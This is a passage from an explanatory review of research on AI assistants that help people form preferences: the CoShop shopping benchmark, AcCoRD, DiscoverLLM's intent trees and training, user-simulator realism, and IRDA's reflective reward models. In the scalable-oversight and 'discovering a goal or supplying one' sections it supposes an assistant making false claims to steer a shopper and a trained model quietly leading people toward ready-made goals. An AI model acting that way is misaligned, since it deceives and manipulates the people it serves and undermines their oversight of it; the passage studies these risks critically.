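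The models showed plenty of examples but described them badly. They tended to repeat the features the shopper had already mentioned, which taught the shopper nothing. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and got the same features again. In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 described items that were not in the catalogue.

Saracay and colleagues tested this diagnosis by replacing the models' descriptions with automatic ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's state completeness rose from 44% to 61% and its team accuracy from 36% to 46%. For gpt-oss-120b, team accuracy rose from 19% to about 30%. Giving the same two models access to the shopper's past purchases or ratings lowered their accuracy on all three catalogues. The gain from longer descriptions is probably larger than it would be with people, since a simulated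 shopper can take in 90 facts about a film and remember them all.

As of the end of October 2026, the CoShop software page listed no results for newer models. The software now uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as its default simulated shopper, while the published results used gpt-oss-120b, so new scores may not be directly comparable with them.

### How much the low scores mean

The formula for sorting features is a rough stand-in for what people know. Someone who has never bought a red dress may still know that they like red. Yet colour counts as a credence feature for 29 of the 100 clothes shoppers, which means they can't want a colour until someone has explained it. The author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers. To unlock it, an assistant would have to write at least a paragraph about authors and happen to include the right one, which seems unreasonable to expect.

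A related problem is that state completeness counts nearly every recorded fact about the target as a preference the shopper ought to form, including a film's budget and production companies. Few people who love a film have any view about who produced it, so a shopper could be well informed in the ordinary sense and still score far below 100%.

Misunderstandings also lowered the scores. A language model identifies which features each of the assistant's questions concerns. In a sample of 50 questions, its answers matched those of human judges 74% of the time. When it found that a question concerned no feature, the judges agreed only 59% of the time, so some shoppers said "I don't know" when they should have had an answer. To see how much this mattered, Saracay and colleagues had two models name the exact catalogue feature behind each move. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 36% to 6%, mostly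 because it got the names wrong. The effect of the original error is still unclear because the check introduced a bigger one.

Team accuracy is also strict, because it gives no credit for a near miss. A second score measures how closely the chosen item resembles the target. For clothes, GPT-5.2's shoppers scored 92 out of 100, compared with 68 for a random pick from 500 search results based on the shopper's opening preferences. Many shoppers who missed the exact garment must have chosen something very similar. For books, GPT-5.2's shoppers scored 77 and a random pick scored 76, so giving credit for near misses doesn't make their performance look much better.

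None of this explains away the main finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell 43 points when it had to ask for information instead of being told everything, and another 24 points when asking was no longer enough. The second drop is the one relevant to preference construction, and it appeared on average in all five models.

### A shopper who never changes their mind

CoShop measures discovery. The target is fixed before the first message, the shopper never forgets anything, and a preference that has entered the state stays there. The shopper is like the tea drinkers in the bandit model, whose true enjoyment of each tea never changed. CoShop advances on that model by letting the assistant talk and by giving different messages different effects.

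CoShop's design doesn't capture why a shopper comes to like something they had seemed to rule out. In one sample conversation, a simulated shopper asked for a simple A-line dress, "nothing too fussy", a phrase the language model playing the shopper had added by itself. GPT-5.2 sensibly asked whether it should rule out ruffles altogether. The target dress had a frill-trimmed collar, puff sleeves and a gathered waist, and when GPT-5.2 eventually showed it, the shopper thought it looked cute. A real person who did this would have either changed their mind or discovered that they had described their taste badly. It would help an assistant to know which, and it might ask. CoShop represents the episode only as more features entering the state.

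Using a fixed target also assumes that the shopper would want that item on reflection. This is fairly reasonable for films and books, because the real customer gave the title a high rating. But for clothes, the target is the last thing the customer bought. They may have regretted buying it, yet an assistant that talked them out of it would score zero.

*AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, covers a wider range of cases. Its assistants buy products or book trips for users whose preferences come in four types. Some are unstated, but the user will reveal them if asked. Some are flexible. Some are triggered, meaning they form only when the assistant mentions a particular feature, as when a runner learns that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist and decides they want a pair. Others are impossible to satisfy, so the user has to settle for something else.

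The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1. In the shopping tasks they completed, they scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on preferences that a question could bring out, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered ones. The shopping tasks contained only about 35 triggered preferences, so these scores are imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. In the travel tasks, where the assistant chose from about 14 options per booking and was more likely to mention the right feature, scores on triggered preferences ranged from 0.20 to 0.66.

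Many of the assistants hardly spoke to the user. Under the standard instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed. A second set of instructions made the models state before every action whether they had an unresolved doubt to raise. This brought no consistent improvement, and in the travel tasks Llama 3.1 asked so many questions that its completion rate fell from 96% to 23%. *AcCoRD* concludes that better instructions are not enough and that models will need training, which fits CoShop's results. Saracay and colleagues also propose training assistants on CoPref users.

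The impossible preferences in *AcCoRD* come closest to a change of mind. A user wants strawberry protein powder, learns that no suitable strawberry powder is available, and accepts vanilla. But the script includes this fallback from the start, and the user changes their belief about what they can get, not how much they like vanilla.

### Supervising an AI that knows more than you

Saracay and colleagues connect their work to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A CoShop shopper faces a small version of this problem, because the assistant has looked through up to 250 items while the shopper sees only five, with descriptions the assistant wrote. If the shopper doesn't know enough to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, their approval means little. In response to the usual worry that the supervisor's knowledge is fixed while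 the AI's keeps growing, Saracay and colleagues point out that the AI could devote part of its effort to informing the supervisor.

Shoppers who hadn't formed all their preferences sometimes missed the target even when the assistant recommended it. On clothes, the target was among GPT-5.2's five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. The researchers then replayed the final choice with shoppers who had formed all their preferences and saw complete descriptions of all five items. For every model, these shoppers picked the target more often than the assistant had ranked it first.

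This result is less encouraging than it looks because the informed shoppers knew every feature of the target, which the assistants never did. For those shoppers, picking it out of a list of five was close to a matching exercise. The experiment shows that a well-informed person can correct an assistant's ranking, but not that an assistant can make someone that well informed. In the conversations, no model got shoppers much more than halfway to that level of knowledge.

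A harder problem is that the system being supervised also does the teaching. In CoShop, an explanation counts if it is long enough and covers the value that the target has. The test does not measure whether the explanation is true or fair. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mentioned cotton but praised linen with false claims, the shopper would still have ended up wanting cotton because the target was made of cotton, while a human shopper might have bought the linen.

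## Training a model to help people form their goals

The models in CoShop had instructions for talking to shoppers but no training for it. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to help people who start a piece of writing or a drawing without quite knowing what they want. In the paper's example, someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the first draft too neutral, and can say only that the tone should be "unique". Asking what kind of unique tone they want doesn't help. They find a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down version too distant. Several turns later, they realise they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

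### Hidden preferences and unformed ones

Tests of conversational assistants more often assume that the person could have answered the question about tone. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on that assumption in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* One language model plays a user with fixed preferences that the assistant cannot see, and another judges whether the assistant's answer satisfies all of them. In one example, the user wants restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, and learned the preference from its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed up on the user's interest in Indian food with questions about regions, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question.

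Results depended heavily on the topic. When users had three preferences and the assistant could ask up to ten questions, the four models tested succeeded in 87% to 93% of medical conversations but only 17% to 50% of shopping ones. The most common mistakes were neglecting a preference the assistant had already learned or applying it only partly. These figures are approximate because a check found that GPT-4o, the judge, followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

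The users in these conversations were passive. They answered questions and volunteered nothing. In a text summarisation task, Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried an active user, who saw a draft summary at every turn and could comment on it instead of answering a question. With the active user, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64% to 100% on patents and from 80% to 100% on news articles. They regard the passive user as more realistic because real people rarely stay as engaged as the active user or know their own preferences as well.

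Both kinds of user know what they want from the start, though. Being free to speak up would not help the person with the essay much, because they don't know what they want. A draft could still help by giving them something to react to.

### A tree of intents

Kim and colleagues call each requirement that a person has for the finished work an intent. They write *I_t* for the set of intents the person has formed by turn *t*, and *R*(*I_t*) for the possible refinements. These are more specific intents that the person has not formed but would adopt if they came across them. After each response from the model,

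*I_{t+1}* = *I_t* plus every refinement in *R*(*I_t*) that the response engages

A response engages a refinement if it asks about the refinement directly or shows something that satisfies it. The person can request only what is already in the set *I_t*, which grows and never shrinks, as in CoPref. CoPref sorts features by the kind of help they need, but here a specific intent can form only after the more general one above it.

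That order arranges the intents in a tree. Someone might start out wanting a poem with an animal in it. Under "animal" comes "pet", which has two branches, "cat" and "indoors", and under "cat" comes "tabby". Kim and colleagues produced such trees in bulk from finished works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the specific requirements that a work satisfied, made them vaguer in stages, and arranged the results from vague to specific. The average work yielded about 27 intents across five or six trees. Crowdworkers checked 314 parent-and-child pairs and found that 86% concerned the same aspect of the work, and that the child was meaningfully more specific in 85% of those.

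Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the user and compares each response with one tree at a time. It starts at the top and continues down a branch as long as the response matches, so one well-chosen draft can reveal several levels at once. If the response contains several options, only one of them has to match.

Near misses also help, since people can learn what they want by seeing what they don't. Every intent starts with a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss in a response scores 0.25. If the response's total exceeds the threshold, the intent moves up one state, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered, and the threshold resets. Otherwise the threshold falls by that total. While an intent is emerging, the user can only hint at it.

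The reward for a response is the number of intents it turns into discovered ones, minus a penalty for length:

reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × tokens above 250, 1)

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model writes. The table follows an invented conversation about the poem, in which "pet" has a threshold of 0.6.

| Turn | What the model does | What happens in the tree | Reward |
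|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a short poem about an eagle | One near miss; the threshold for "pet" falls to 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks what kind of animal the user would like | Nothing | 0 |
| 3 | Offers two openings, about a wolf and a whale | Two near misses score 0.5; "pet" is emerging | 0 |
| 4 | Offers three openings, about a goldfish, a parrot and a cat asleep on a sofa, in 350 tokens | "Pet", "cat" and "indoors" are discovered | 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 |
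| 5 | Asks whether the cat should be black, ginger or tabby | "Tabby" is discovered | 1 |

After the first two turns, the user can say only that something about the animal feels wrong. After the third, they can hint that it should be smaller. Although the third turn brought the user closer to discovering their intent, it scores nothing because the formula counts only discovered intents. The question in turn 5 works because, unlike the one in turn 2, it names the answer.

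### Discovering a goal or supplying one

The tree is complete before the conversation begins, and "cat" is the right answer only because the original poem had a cat in it. A real person with no settled idea might have been just as happy with the whale, and might have chosen it if the model had developed that opening further. A model that learns from this reward could learn to lead people to ready-made goals. The person might not notice, because adopting a suggestion can feel much like discovering what they already wanted.

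Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They assume that people have latent intents they would recognise, but accept that in practice some people may have no direction at all and build their goals entirely in the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence. They point out that in their model the assistant can only bring up possibilities the user is already disposed towards. They leave relaxing the assumption to future work.

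This is a good defence of the simulation. No argument or repetition can make the simulated user want a whale. The model can't see the user's tree, and trees differ between users, so pushing everyone towards the same goal would earn little reward. The model earns reward mainly by offering a range of options likely to include the right one.

The defence does not extend to people whose goals are still forming. The simulated user never adopts anything outside its tree, so the training contains no examples of a suggestion leading someone astray and does not teach the model to avoid this. Training penalises wrong options only for their length. A real person could adopt the model's best guess at what a typical story contains as their goal simply because it was one of three choices.

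### Training and results

To create training data, Kim and colleagues had two existing models respond at every turn: GPT-4o-mini and a version of GPT-4.1 instructed to explore ideas with the user. They continued the conversation with the response that received the higher reward. They did this for 500 works in each of three domains: stories from a Reddit writing forum, news articles, and drawings in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. For stories, the average reward was 1.59 for the chosen responses and 0.41 for the rejected ones.

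They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B in up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate the winning conversations. Direct preference optimisation made the winning response to each message more likely relative to the losing one. Only Qwen went through the last stage, in which it produced its own responses and learned from their rewards. The resulting communication policy has no fixed rule for when to ask, show or write.

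The evaluation used 100 new works per domain, with five turns per conversation. Kim and colleagues compared their models with the original models, the originals instructed to be interactive, and CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to collaborate through follow-ups and clarifying questions. The discovery score in the table is the percentage of intents the simulated user discovered, excluding intents that were uncovered by every model or by none.

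| Model and domain | Untrained | With instructions | CollabLLM | Best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stories | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, articles | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawings | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, stories | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, articles | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawings | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.9 |

Training added between 4 and 7 points over the best alternative in four of the six rows, and little or nothing in the other two. The last column favors training because it takes the best of three or four trained versions in each row, and no single recipe was best in every row. Qwen after the first two stages scored 42.6 on drawings, below the untrained model. Conversations also got shorter. The best Qwen version for stories used about 2,050 tokens per conversation, compared with 3,010 for Qwen with instructions.

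Discovering more intents did not always lead to better work. At the end of each conversation the model produced a final piece, and GPT-5.1 judged how many of the most specific intents the piece satisfied. On stories, the Llama version that scored 42.4 for discovery satisfied 28.4% of these intents, while untrained Llama satisfied 30.0%. No model satisfied more than 39% in any domain.

How the models responded explains much of the difference in discovery. Kim and colleagues found that in Qwen's story conversations, the untrained model stuck to a single draft throughout 91% of three-turn runs. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it offered several options or questions in every turn of 43% of the runs. The later stages of training produced a mixture of the two approaches, which worked better because users often have to see one option developed before they can form a more specific wish. In one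 conversation about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the chief executive, untrained Qwen kept revising details of the same story. The trained model offered three different directions, and the user realised they wanted a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology.

Llama got worse with instructions because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and CollabLLM had the same problem. The simulator's rules guarantee part of this result, because they prevent the user from thinking about a question and coming up with an answer, as a real person asked about tone might. But the trained Llama's advantage doesn't depend entirely on users who can't answer. Kim and colleagues also ran CollabLLM's own test, in which the simulated user has a complete article in mind and can answer questions. Their trained Llama again came closest to the intended article, scoring 0.274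 on a measure of matching text, compared with 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM.

The training also carried over to new kinds of work. Kim and colleagues took the Llama versions trained only on stories and tested them on travel plans, data visualisation code, research abstracts, website components and prompts for image generators, with ten examples of each. The version trained with preference optimisation alone scored 54.6, compared with 48.8 for Llama with instructions, 47.8 for Llama without them, and 35.0 for the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. CollabLLM was narrowly ahead on data visualisation. In a separate check on the original three domains, the trained model kept its lead when GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user. But every user in these two checks formed intents by moving down a tree, so the results don't show that people form them that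 way.

### From simulated users to real ones

Training an assistant to score higher with simulated users may not make it much more useful to real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulators and had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained against a language model told to play a user beat the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. One trained against a simulator fitted to real people's messages won 58% of the time. On a separate set of real tasks, the gap between these two assistants was widest in creative writing.

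*DiscoverLLM* also uses a language model to play the user, but with stricter rules about what the user may know and say. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found that the simulated users were too cooperative, showed little real uncertainty and gave more positive feedback than the people did. *DiscoverLLM*'s rules address the lack of uncertainty, but its simulated users express uncertainty only where the tree requires it.

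Kim and colleagues therefore also tested their model on people. They recruited 75 crowdworkers who all used AI at work at least weekly, and asked each to write a story, poem or personal essay on a topic from a list. Each person worked with untrained Qwen, Qwen with instructions or the trained Qwen for at least eight turns. Participants rated the conversation every three turns, and at the end rated both the conversation and the finished piece from 1 to 10.

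The trained model received higher scores on both final ratings, and its users were more satisfied by the third turn and finished at least as quickly as the others. But the margins were small. 84% of its users rated the conversation 8 or higher, compared with 80% for untrained Qwen and 72% for Qwen with instructions. Those percentages would fit groups of 25, which would mean 21, 20 and 18 people.

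The study provides little evidence on whether the model leads people to ready-made goals. Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction and time, and people can be satisfied with a goal that the model supplied. Some participants wrote that the model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs", but they could have written this whether it had uncovered their wishes or they had adopted its suggestions. Others found its options "a bit standardised", which matters more if people take their goals from those options. A more direct test would randomly assign different sets of options to people with the same topic and measure how closely their final goals followed the options they saw.

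Kim and colleagues used the 75 conversations to check their assumption that people never abandon an intent. A language model flagged possible reversals, and the researchers reviewed each one. They found genuine reversals in only four conversations, such as a switch from fantasy to realism or from free verse to rhyme. That supports the assumption for short writing tasks, but the average session lasted 15 minutes and participants had little at stake. People may also have kept their first idea because the model had already written a polished draft of it. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to move away from finished-looking AI output, and give this as a reason for exploring in small steps.

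*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulates users whose intent changes during a conversation. Each user's last request is a task with a known answer, and the earlier requests are invented by working backwards from it. This makes the assistant's final answer easy to check, but the user arrives at the same request whatever the assistant says.

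## A reflective conversation that builds a personal reward model

A writer who works out what they want from a story can check the result by reading it, but someone who wants an AI agent to behave respectfully has to say what that means for thousands of situations they will never see. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduced Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a conversation to help people do this. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is a shorter account of the first paper's two studies.

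The conversation produces a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how well it fits someone's preferences. Developers usually train one reward model on many people's ratings, then train an agent to score highly on it. Blair and colleagues object that pooling the ratings hides how disagreements are settled and can override minorities. If each person has their own reward model, whoever combines the models has to choose a rule for doing so and can defend it. Blair's later thesis, *Deliberative Machines* (2025), pairs IRDA with methods for writing consensus statements that are fair to people who disagree.

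### Using a conversation as a reward model

One person will not rate thousands of examples, so a personal reward model has to work from only a few. IRDA uses what Blair and colleagues call a verbal reward model. A language model takes a description of a new behaviour, along with the person's comments on a few examples, and predicts whether the person would approve. The conversation is part of the model's prompt, so the model doesn't need to be retrained for each user.

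The idea comes from *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). One of its tests used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. GPT-3 had to infer which offers a user would want to reject, such as any below 30%. With ten labelled examples and no explanations, it judged new offers about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on the same ten. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the classifier, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy with one example fell by about 32 percentage points.

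A sentence explaining the user's reasons can therefore replace many labels. In Kwon and colleagues' method, the user writes the prompt once, before training starts, and gets no reply, whereas IRDA responds to what the user writes.

### The conversation, step by step

In the first study, participants watched a simple game on a grid of six squares by six. The grid contains apples and garbage, and divides into four orchards, each belonging to one agent. A blue agent earns points for picking apples. Of the three grey agents, two stand still and one moves around. The person has to explain when the blue agent is behaving respectfully, and the conversation goes like this:

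1. The system takes a pool of more than 1,000 recorded runs of the game and sorts them into groups of similar runs, using a standard method called k-means clustering. From each group it picks the run closest to the group's average, so that a handful of examples covers very different behaviour.
2. The person watches each example and writes one to three sentences on whether the agent was respectful, and why.
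3. A language model reads the comments, along with a text version of each run. It guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. In the preprint's example, it guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It then suggests considering whether the agent picks up garbage or steals other agents' apples.
4. The person replies to the guess and the suggestions. If their view has changed, they can go back to step 2 and comment on the examples again. This repeats until they say their view is stable.
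5. The system looks through a separate pool of runs for the one its reward model is least sure about, and asks the person to explain that one too.

To find the least certain run in step 5, the system calculates

*U* = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|

where *p*₁ is the probability that the language model gives to the word "respectful" and *p*₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful". If a run gets 0.55 and 0.45, then *U* = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If another gets 0.92 and 0.08, then *U* = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. The system asks about the first run, adds the person's explanation to the conversation, and recalculates *U* for the rest. It stops when the highest *U* falls below a set threshold.

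The finished reward model gives a run a reward of 1 if *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀, and 0 otherwise. These two runs would therefore earn the same reward, even though *p*₁ and *p*₀ were nearly equal in the first.

*U* measures the language model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with the person's. Suppose the agent enters a neighbour's orchard while the neighbour is away, and the language model gives "respectful" a probability of 0.92. The person may never have thought about absent owners, and this run might change their whole definition, but the system is unlikely to show it to them because the model's uncertainty is low. The system invites the person to revise their view in steps 3 and 4. Step 5 is elicitation, since the person is supposed to have settled their view by then.

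### Twenty-one definitions of respect

The first study had 21 participants aged 18 to 39, recruited at the University of Waterloo. To save time, Blair and colleagues let each person go back at most once and limited step 5 to one round. The reward model used four examples per person. The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone labelled the same 50 runs as respectful or disrespectful and took part in a ten-minute interview.

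The researchers tested each reward model on 20 of that person's 50 labels. Because one label was much more common than the other, they used balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on respectful runs and its accuracy on disrespectful runs. If 16 of the 20 runs were disrespectful, a model that always answered "disrespectful" would have an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

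IRDA's balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version of Kwon and colleagues' method without the reflection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 5 to 13 percentage points (p = .002).

People differed widely in what they meant by respect. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in the conversations, including whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, followed other agents around, or picked up garbage before taking apples. One participant used a single feature and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. On average, two participants shared 36% of the features that either of them used. Agreement on the 50 labels was 0.336 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

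Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the other 30 labels, without comments. Separate networks for each person averaged 59% accuracy, while a single network trained on everyone's labels scored 48%, no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that participants had fundamentally different values, and that the disagreement was more than noise.

The second network's failure doesn't show much. Its 630 training labels covered at most 50 different runs, because everyone labelled the same ones. Participants agreed with each other more often than chance, so a network that had learned the majority's view should have done better than guessing. This one evidently hadn't learned even that, which suggests it had too few different runs to learn from. The separate networks are better evidence, since scores above 50% mean individuals were applying some pattern of their own.

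### Nine people and a self-driving car

The second study used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a set of scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each choice hits different people or animals. Nine participants, again from Waterloo, each discussed six examples with the system and then labelled 50 dilemmas.

| Method | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Car dilemmas (accuracy) |
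|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

IRDA outperformed the version without reflection by 12 points, or between two and three of the 20 test dilemmas per person. This is weak evidence because it comes from only nine people. The confidence interval ran from 4 to 27 points, and the p-value was .05. The preprint described the difference as significant, but the 2025 paper no longer does.

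The ordinary networks did much better here. Participants agreed more about the dilemmas (kappa = 0.46), and eight of the nine considered both the number of deaths and whether the pedestrians were obeying traffic rules. The networks in the table also had an advantage because they received each dilemma as 26 numbers describing features such as the number of people and whether they were crossing legally. Networks given pictures instead scored 67% when trained on one person's labels and 77% when trained on everyone's. Blair and colleagues state in the preprint that IRDA consistently outperformed the other approaches in this study, but that can't be true of networks with all 30 labels.

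Blair and colleagues describe IRDA as more sample-efficient than these networks, and in the first study it did better with four examples than they did with 30. But it took more of people's time. In the first study, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes, half as long as the conversation. Participants in the second study took about 12 minutes to label 50 dilemmas, so 30 labels would have taken roughly seven. The conversation took over 18 minutes and produced a less accurate model.

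Neither study used its reward model to train an agent. Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained on a verbal reward model were about as accurate as the reward model itself, so with the accuracy these two studies reached, an agent would learn much behaviour that its user dislikes. Both studies used language models that are now old, and Blair and colleagues expected better models to improve the results.

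Some later systems infer preferences from a user's past choices instead of a conversation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate possible reasons why a user had preferred one chatbot answer to another, and kept the reasons that helped predict the user's other choices. The model then turned these into a readable description of the user for use in a prompt. With the best of these prompts, a language model picked the user's preferred answer 62% of the time for one set of real users and 58% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The test deliberately used pairs on which automatic judges disagreed. *P-GenRM* (2026) also found that an inferred description of the user improved a language model's predictions. This approach requires no effort from the user, but it assumes that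 their past choices reflect preferences they already have, and it gives them no opportunity to reconsider those preferences.

### What the accuracy gain measures

The accuracy score, like the one for GATE's interviews, measures how well IRDA predicts people's later judgements. It does not show whether those judgements improved, because participants labelled the test cases only after the conversation and the researchers had no independent standard for a good definition of respect.

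The order of events also favours IRDA whenever someone changes their mind. According to the preprint, the version without reflection used the same participants' comments from before they saw the guess and the suggestions. (The 2025 paper suggests that this version may also have included the example from step 5.) Suppose a participant starts out caring only about whether the agent stays in its orchard, then accepts the suggestion that garbage matters too, and this changes their verdict on 4 of the 20 test runs. A model that had learned their original rule perfectly would get 16 right, or 80%, while a model also given their reply could get all 20. The 20-point gain would come entirely from the change of mind, and it would be just as large if the new rule were foolish.

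Blair and colleagues instead conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when the preferences stay the same. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second went back to revise their comments, yet IRDA did better in both. Their explanation is plausible, since a person who confirms or corrects a guess about their reasoning gives the system useful information. But IRDA's reward model also had more of the person's words to work from. Given how much one explanation helped GPT-3 in the ultimatum game, the extra text might have raised accuracy without any reflection. A fairer comparison would have asked some participants to write just as much about their reasons without seeing a guess or any suggestions.

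The number of people who went back is also a poor measure of how many changed their minds, because going back meant commenting on the same examples again, and someone could adopt a new criterion in their reply without doing so. People rarely take up an offer to revise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over two weeks. In one experiment, participants saw a window asking them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Yet on the controversial cases, 12% to 14% of their answers differed from their usual answer to the same case.

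Those people had no AI system making suggestions, so some of the change in IRDA's participants may have been ordinary inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same in a larger study of kidney decisions. Its 404 participants gave a different answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, and others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but that it is hard to tell them apart from choices alone. IRDA's participants labelled each test case only once, so even the size of their inconsistency is unknown.

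### Where the new criteria came from

The interviews are the best evidence that anyone's preferences changed. Many participants in the first study started with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and described a more detailed one by the end. Blair and colleagues name five who said that the system's guess or suggestions led them to reconsider. The suggestions helped two of them narrow down what mattered, and two others came to think about respect in new ways. In the second study, one participant "realized the need to consider new factors" as more dilemmas came up, while another kept the same rules throughout.

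Some of this may have happened without the suggestions. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a paper on a tool for checking AI output, notes that people often develop new criteria while evaluating examples. Participants labelled 50 cases before the interviews, so the labelling could also have changed their definitions.

On a favourable reading, the suggestions reminded people of things they already cared about. A person may well think it rude to take a neighbour's apples but not mention it, because none of their few examples showed an agent doing so. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011), a study of flat-hunting, supports this reading. Its search tool suggested flats that students would probably like best if they had one more preference than they had stated so far. Twenty students searched first without these suggestions and then with them, before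 looking through all 100 flats and picking the best one. Their earlier choices matched this pick 45% of the time without suggestions and 80% with them. Another 20 students used the two versions in the opposite order, and their choices matched 72% of the time with suggestions and then 67% without, so the improvement wasn't just a result of searching twice.

These students could check their choices against a list of real flats, while IRDA's participants had no similar reference for judging respect. Even with the list, the suggestions may have changed what the students were looking for. In the first group, the average price of the chosen flat rose from about 587 to 613 francs after the students saw suggestions. The researchers think the students had discovered features worth paying for, but landlords might also have wanted that increase.

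The less favourable reading is that the language model supplied the criteria and people adopted them because they sounded reasonable. The two features that the system suggests in the preprint's example, garbage and stolen apples, are both among the 12 that the researchers found in the conversations. That is weak evidence by itself, because there isn't much else to care about in a 6-by-6 grid of apples and garbage. The variety of people's definitions doesn't rule out influence either, because the system based its suggestions on each person's comments. The transcripts could help by showing which features people mentioned only after the first suggestion.

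Participants' own accounts can't settle the matter. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people who received AI advice based on their personal context felt more influenced by the AI than others did. Recognising the influence did not appear to help them resist it, and they rated the AI no less favourably in other respects. If IRDA's suggestions worked similarly, a participant could correctly report that the system had changed their definition of respect and still be unable to say whether they would have reached the new definition on their own.

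Blair and colleagues asked participants in interviews whether they could explain their labels, whether any had been hard to decide, and whether their labelling had changed over time. They did not set out to measure endorsement, meaning whether a person looking back approves of a change in their preferences and of how it came about. A participant who had adopted the garbage rule but thought it silly by the time of the interview would have counted as someone whose definition had evolved.

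## Interviews that ask which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what matters in a difficult situation, then asked them which of the resulting values were wiser than others. The wisdom questions were about changes in fictional people. Blair and colleagues never asked their participants the similar question of whether a new definition of respect was better than the old one. Unlike IRDA, this method, called Moral Graph Elicitation, is meant to produce one set of values for a model that everyone uses.

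### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in choosing, but not merely as a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects what they cherish, so only that one counts as a value.

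The system describes a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. One person trying to be honest pays attention to the limits of their evidence, another to how a listener might misread their words, and a third to whether they can say the words without inner resistance. "Honesty" therefore covers at least three values. The system writes each value on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

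A card differs from a preference because it records the reason for a choice. In the example of the two jobs, the half point per minute shows how much a person dislikes commuting, but a card might show that they want to be home while their children are awake. A card also differs from a slogan such as "pro-choice", which expresses a position on abortion, because it might describe what an adviser should look for, such as actions that affirm the person's autonomy.

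### From an opinion to a card

Participants chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at his computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

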